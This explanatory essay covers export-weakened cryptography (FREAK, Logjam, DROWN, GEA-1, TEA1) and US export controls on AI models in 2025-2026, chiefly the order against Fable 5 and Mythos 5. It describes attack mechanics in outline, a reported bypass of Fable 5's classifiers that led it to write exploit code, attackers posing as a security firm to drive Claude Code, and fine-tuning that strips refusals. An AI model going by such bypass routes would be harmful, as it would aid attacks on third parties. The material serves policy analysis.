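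The record was still 896 bits on December 1, 2026, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The site estimates that the 2048-bit keys now standard on the web are 35 billion times harder to factor, and credits the new records to better engineering, not new mathematics. The security of 1024-bit keys is more doubtful. Weis thinks that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break them. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to factor these keys and to forge their signatures, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

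### Logjam

On May 20, 2015, researchers made public a second attack, which they called Logjam. It targeted Diffie-Hellman connections instead of RSA ones. FREAK had depended on faulty browsers, but Logjam worked against browsers that followed the TLS standard correctly.

In Diffie-Hellman, the server chooses a large public prime p, a public number g and a secret number b. It sends g^b mod p, the remainder when g^b is divided by p. The browser picks its own secret a and sends back g^a mod p. Both sides can then compute g^(ab) mod p, their shared secret. To find it, an eavesdropper has to work out b from g^b mod p, a problem called the discrete logarithm. The export version was the same except that p could have at most 512 bits.

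The server signs its message so that nobody can replace it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the signature covered p, g, g^b and the random numbers from both sides, but not the cipher suite that the server had chosen. An attacker could therefore request export Diffie-Hellman from the server and pass the signed reply, with its 512-bit prime, to a browser that had requested ordinary Diffie-Hellman. Both kinds of message have the same format, so the browser could not detect that the reply was meant for an export connection. It could protect itself only by refusing short primes, which browsers at the time did not do.

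The attacker then has to find b while the browser waits. Every RSA key contains a different number to factor, so breaking one does not help break another. In Diffie-Hellman, nearly all the work of computing discrete logarithms with the number field sieve depends only on p, so an attacker can do that work once, store the results in a large table, and find any particular b with a short final calculation.

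For each of the two most common 512-bit primes, Adrian and colleagues spent about 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores collecting numerical relations, then 120 hours on a 36-machine cluster solving the resulting system of equations, which had 2.2 million unknowns. This took about a week per prime. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut this from a week to two days. Once the work for a prime was done, a single server broke individual connections in 70 seconds on average.

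Few servers generated their own primes. Of the popular sites that supported export Diffie-Hellman, 82% used the prime written into Apache, and another 10% used a second prime. Experts had considered sharing primes harmless, and for long primes it still seems to be. But a week of computing on a single short prime was enough to attack most of the vulnerable sites.

Seventy seconds is longer than most browsers will wait, but the researchers found ways around this time limit. Firefox restarted its timer whenever it received a warning message, so an attacker could keep a connection open indefinitely. Some servers used the same b for many connections, and Microsoft's software kept it for two hours. Some browsers began sending data before the final check was complete, so an attacker could record that data and decrypt it later.

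In early 2015 Logjam affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains, and 3.4% of all web servers with trusted certificates. Mail was more exposed, with 14.8% of servers that pass mail between providers using optional encryption affected, according to the researchers' website (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and Chrome later stopped using this form of Diffie-Hellman.

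### DROWN

A third attack, published in March 2016, used the 40-bit symmetric keys. It worked through SSL 2, Netscape's 1995 protocol. Modern browsers no longer used SSL 2, but *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) counted 6 million servers that still supported it, or 17% of all those offering secure web pages.

The attacker records about 1,000 modern TLS connections in which the browser has encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key. The attacker alters one of these encrypted secrets and sends it to any server that accepts SSL 2 and has the same RSA key, such as the company's mail server. An SSL 2 server replies with a message encrypted under the new connection's key before the other side has proved that it knows that key. In export mode the attacker can try all 2^40 possible keys. The attacker learns from the result whether the altered secret had the right format when the server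 decrypted it and, if it did, part of its contents. After about 40,000 probes the attacker can reconstruct one of the original secrets and read that connection.

The full attack took less than 8 hours and cost $440 in rented computing. It threatened 33% of secure web servers, about twice as many as supported SSL 2 themselves, because organisations used the same RSA key on several machines. On servers that still had a bug present in OpenSSL from 1998 to early 2015, one ordinary processor could complete the attack in under a minute. Users could not protect themselves against either version, because their browsers never used SSL 2. Operators also responded more slowly than they had to FREAK. Adrian found that 28% of servers were still vulnerable 25 days later.

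### Weakened ciphers in phones and radios

European standards bodies also had to satisfy export rules, and they hid the weakness inside the cipher. Buyers of phones and radios saw a key that looked long enough to be secure, without the warning that web server operators had from the word "export" in a cipher suite's name.

GEA-1 is a cipher from 1998 that encrypted mobile data on second-generation phone networks. Its key has 64 bits. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design, and their paper *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) shows that two of the cipher's three internal registers, which together hold 64 bits, could start in only 2^40 states. Breaking GEA-1 therefore takes about as much work as breaking a cipher with a 40-bit key. The researchers tried a million random designs of the same type and none came close to being as weak, so the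 weakness is very unlikely to be an accident. ETSI, the European standards institute responsible for the cipher, said that it had followed export regulations limiting GEA-1's strength. The industry barred GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers found it in several models released in 2018. Amzaleg and Dinur (2022) recovered a GEA-1 key in two and a half hours on a laptop.

TEA1 is weaker still. It is a cipher in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, ports, railways and power companies use in many countries. ETSI intended TEA1 for commercial users and for sales outside Europe. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the secret cipher from a radio and announced in 2023 that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An ordinary laptop can try every 32-bit key in about a minute. ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and again pointed to export controls. In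 2025 the same firm examined an extra layer of encryption that some TETRA users buy for sensitive traffic, and found a version that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Radios last for decades, and many cannot switch to another cipher without new software or hardware.

### How much the export rules caused

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before Netscape's engineers drafted SSL 3.0. That seems right, because without the rules nobody would have had a reason to add a second, shorter RSA key to a protocol that already had a long one. The shorter key also required an extra message, which the faulty browsers mishandled. The 512-bit primes in Logjam and the 40-bit keys in the general form of DROWN were also there because of the export limit.

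But each attack also needed a mistake that no regulation required. In FREAK, browsers accepted a key they had not requested, and servers reused keys for far longer than the designers had advised. Logjam depended on a signature that left out the chosen suite, which was poor design regardless of what the suites contained. DROWN depended on SSL 2's premature reply and on organisations that used one key for everything. One of Green's readers therefore objected that FREAK was about bugs, not a government backdoor.

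Neglect can cause this kind of damage without export law. In 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that pushed browsers back to SSL 3.0 and exploited a flaw in its ordinary, full-strength encryption. Old web software would have been dangerous in 2015 even if the US government had never limited key lengths. The limit added modes that were breakable by design to nearly every server and library, along with special code to choose between them and the strong ones. The law stopped requiring those modes in 2000, and the industry is responsible for leaving them in place for the next fifteen years. Still, a government can repeal an order to weaken a shared standard far more easily than it can remove the weakness.

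### Evidence of real attacks

No one has publicly documented a criminal or a government using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN against a real victim. The DROWN researchers said they had no reason to think that anyone had used their attack before they announced it. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no one used FREAK or Logjam, because those attacks are harder to notice. The victim sees a normal page with a valid certificate, and the server receives what looks like a request from an old browser for an export suite. DROWN leaves thousands of odd SSL 2 connections in a server's logs.

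The best evidence of a government exploiting this kind of weakness involves keys longer than the export limit allowed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe an NSA system that decrypted traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to link their offices. Adrian and colleagues argued that the system is consistent with an attack on a shared 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, which would use the same shortcut as Logjam on a far larger scale. They estimated that hardware costing about $13 million could prepare the attack on one such prime in a year, and that anyone who did this for the most common prime could eavesdrop on connections to 66% of VPN servers. They acknowledged that the NSA might have got the keys some other way. If they are right about the attack, the export limit was not to blame, because a 1024-bit prime is twice as long as it allowed.

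The journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that other Snowden documents describe British and American agencies collecting TETRA radio traffic, including Argentine military and leadership communications in 2010. The documents do not mention TEA1's shortened key, and Midnight Blue's researchers said they could not tell whether the agencies had used it.

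## Caps on AI models in 2025 and 2026, and the argument from encryption

The US government has twice used export rules to restrict AI models rather than the chips that train them. In January 2025 it set a numerical threshold to restrict the most heavily trained models, then dropped the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered one company to block foreigners' access to two named models, and lifted the order 18 days later.

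### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office once called the Bureau of Export Administration, issued the AI Diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries: 18 allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and every other country had a cap on how many it could buy.

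The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the control was meant for the most advanced models. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4 and its contemporaries took about a tenth as many operations.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, needed no licence whatever their size, because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free. The threshold would therefore "float upwards", as the National Law Review put it, whenever someone published a bigger open model. This made a version of the old foreign availability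 test part of the threshold.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The control on weights remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation that removed it returned to controlling hardware, adding licensing requirements for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

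### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem to seek or give help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better than every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting such flaws.

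Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the letter was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

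The letter used a procedure that lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country, except lawful permanent residents. The letter also did not explain what military use was at issue.

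The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had pointed out several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) reports that the only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report also thought the order was an overreaction.

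The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and passes them to an older model.

Like Anthropic, Netscape had sold one product at two strengths and kept the stronger one from most of the world. But Netscape made its weaker edition to satisfy the government, which let foreigners have it. Anthropic had divided its model on its own initiative, and the June order barred foreigners from both versions. A software company in 1993 knew that a 40-bit product would be approved for export, but the order set no capability level below which a model could go abroad, so Anthropic had to negotiate to have the restrictions lifted.

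The two cases are more alike in their effect on Americans. Like Netscape, Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners online, so Americans lost access to both models for over two weeks.

### Equivalents elsewhere

Commentators who compare the order with the encryption controls usually begin with foreign availability. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order achieved little because it did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a British government test, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts. The experts who designed the test estimated that the attack would take a skilled person 20 hours.

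In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat two foreign model releases as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". The order could have influenced only the timing and advertising of these releases, since a leading model can't be trained overnight. As broader evidence, Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This measures popularity on one platform, and cheap models can be popular without being the most capable.

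The usual reply is that some parts of AI can be controlled in ways that encryption could not, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but argues that a trained model is a file that anyone can send abroad in seconds. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, likewise notes that controls on software and data have a much worse record than controls on physical goods.

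Cody's point holds for weights that someone has published or stolen, but not for Fable 5, whose weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled while users sent it questions over the Internet. The order cut off every user in the world within hours, which no official could have done with PGP. Even Corgea, a security company that says on its blog that the 1990s already settled this argument, concedes that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint".

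A rival can partly get around that chokepoint by sending a hosted model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Chip controls are also contested. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls pushed China into building a cheaper industry of its own, which narrowed the gap between the two countries.

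The strength of the foreign availability argument therefore depends largely on whether a hosted model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can. Anthropic's evidence suggests that freely available models could also produce the behaviour that alarmed the government in Fable 5, so the argument is strong against the order as it applied to Fable. It is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says has no equal. Even for Mythos 5, a control would work only until an open model matched it.

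### Thresholds that go out of date

The 40-bit limit stayed the same for years while the cost of trying every possible key fell sharply. The drafters of the Diffusion rule avoided that mistake for model weights by tying the threshold to the largest open model, so it could rise without an official having to agree to each increase.

But the size of the largest open model is a poor guide to danger. If a company had published a model that could help someone build a weapon, the rule would have exempted every closed model that took less computing to train, including equally dangerous ones. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to deny rivals what they cannot get elsewhere, but it does nothing to keep a dangerous ability rare. Training computation is also only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of it, so the models just under a fixed limit become more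 capable every year.

The chip caps in the same rule, by contrast, would have become more restrictive over time, because they allowed a fixed amount of computing power while leading developers used more and more. Most middle-tier countries could have imported computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. CSIS calculated that this equaled about 13,200 of the newer GB300 chips and would equal only about 6,400 of the chips expected in 2027.

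Revising a threshold therefore helps only if the revision is based on the right measurements. For a capability cap, somebody would have to keep measuring what models can do and what they add to the tools people already have.

### Lawful users and other people

Another lesson from the 1990s is that weakening a product mainly hurts people who obey the law. As Corgea writes, attackers "were never going to be the ones filing for the export license". Cody points out that Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that the order took the tool away from American defenders. The stricter classifier does smaller but lasting harm of the same kind, because it now blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

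The analogy with encryption is weakest on the question of who can be harmed. A 40-bit key exposed its user and the people they wrote to, and a longer key would have protected them without giving them a means of attacking anyone. Governments objected that strong encryption helps criminals hide, but hiding a plan is different from helping to carry it out. Attackers can use a model that finds software flaws to harm people who have never used the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the tool carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

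Cody, by contrast, concludes from the same incident that no rule can separate attack from defence, because both use the same technology. The attackers pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and a request from a real firm would have looked the same. An earlier attempt at such a rule supports him. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that had also restricted encryption, agreed to control "intrusion software". The definition was so broad that it covered ordinary security testing, and the Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule.

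A seller can, however, check who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and the encryption rules had a similar exception for banks. This only works for vetted customers, which excludes most of the independent researchers and small firms that Corgea wants to protect.

### Measuring a key and measuring a model

A cipher's key length sets the maximum number of keys an attacker must try, so the NSA could know before approving a product the most computation it would need to read the traffic. Tests of a model give only a lower bound on what it can do, because a model that fails an attack might still succeed with a better prompt, more attempts or additional tools. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so an evaluator who had stopped after three could easily have reported that it could not do the task. A cap requires assurance that a model can do *no more*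 than the permitted amount, and tests cannot fully provide that.

The strength of a model's safeguards is also uncertain. Anthropic thinks that probably no model's safeguards can be made impossible to bypass, so a regulator has to decide which bypasses matter. According to the company, the industry has not agreed on how to grade bypasses, and governments have not agreed on when to act. It has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A bypass scores low on the first measure if weaker models can already do the same thing, which is the foreign availability test again.

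The Diffusion rule used training computation because it is easier to measure than capability. However, training computation only roughly indicates how capable a model is.

### Caps on weights that anyone can download

The safeguards on Fable 5 depend on Anthropic running the model, which lets the company replace a classifier in two weeks, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, publishing Fable 5's weights would give away most of Mythos 5. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve this, because a little further training usually removes the refusals, much as Fortify restored 128-bit keys to exported browsers.

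A more durable method is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not noticeably damage their other abilities.

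In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The method worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

These results make a cap on open weights more plausible than it looked a few years ago, at least against an attacker with little money. The cap would not be permanent, because an attacker with enough data and computing can still undo it with further training, and both get cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned. Biology may also be an easier case than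 software. Finding flaws in software draws on the same knowledge as writing it, so a developer who filtered out material on finding flaws would probably end up with a model that was worse at programming.

No government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts this but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A cap on open weights would have to apply before release, which raises the question Bernstein's lawsuit left unsettled.

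### Weights as speech, and access as an export

The judges who sided with Bernstein reasoned that cryptographers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so weights seem more like the finished program that a computer runs. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and a licensing rule would restrict that exchange. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. That seems prudent, because the Bernstein majority objected to vague grounds, the lack of a firm deadline and the absence of court review, and a law could avoid all three without first deciding whether weights are speech.

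The June order raised a different legal question, because Anthropic was not publishing anything. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code but exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. He still found the order's legal basis "facially plausible", because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

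The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. The government lifted the order a week later. Anthropic does not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected that the order followed no clear and transparent process set by law. Software companies had made a similar complaint about encryption licences to the National Research Council.

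### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order in June, by contrast, cut off people who only wanted to use a model over the Internet.

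The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

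The exemption matters to the American debate because much of the foreign availability argument depends on Chinese open-weight models. Those already released will stay available whatever Beijing decides, but the supply of new ones is less certain because officials could refuse even a simplified licence.
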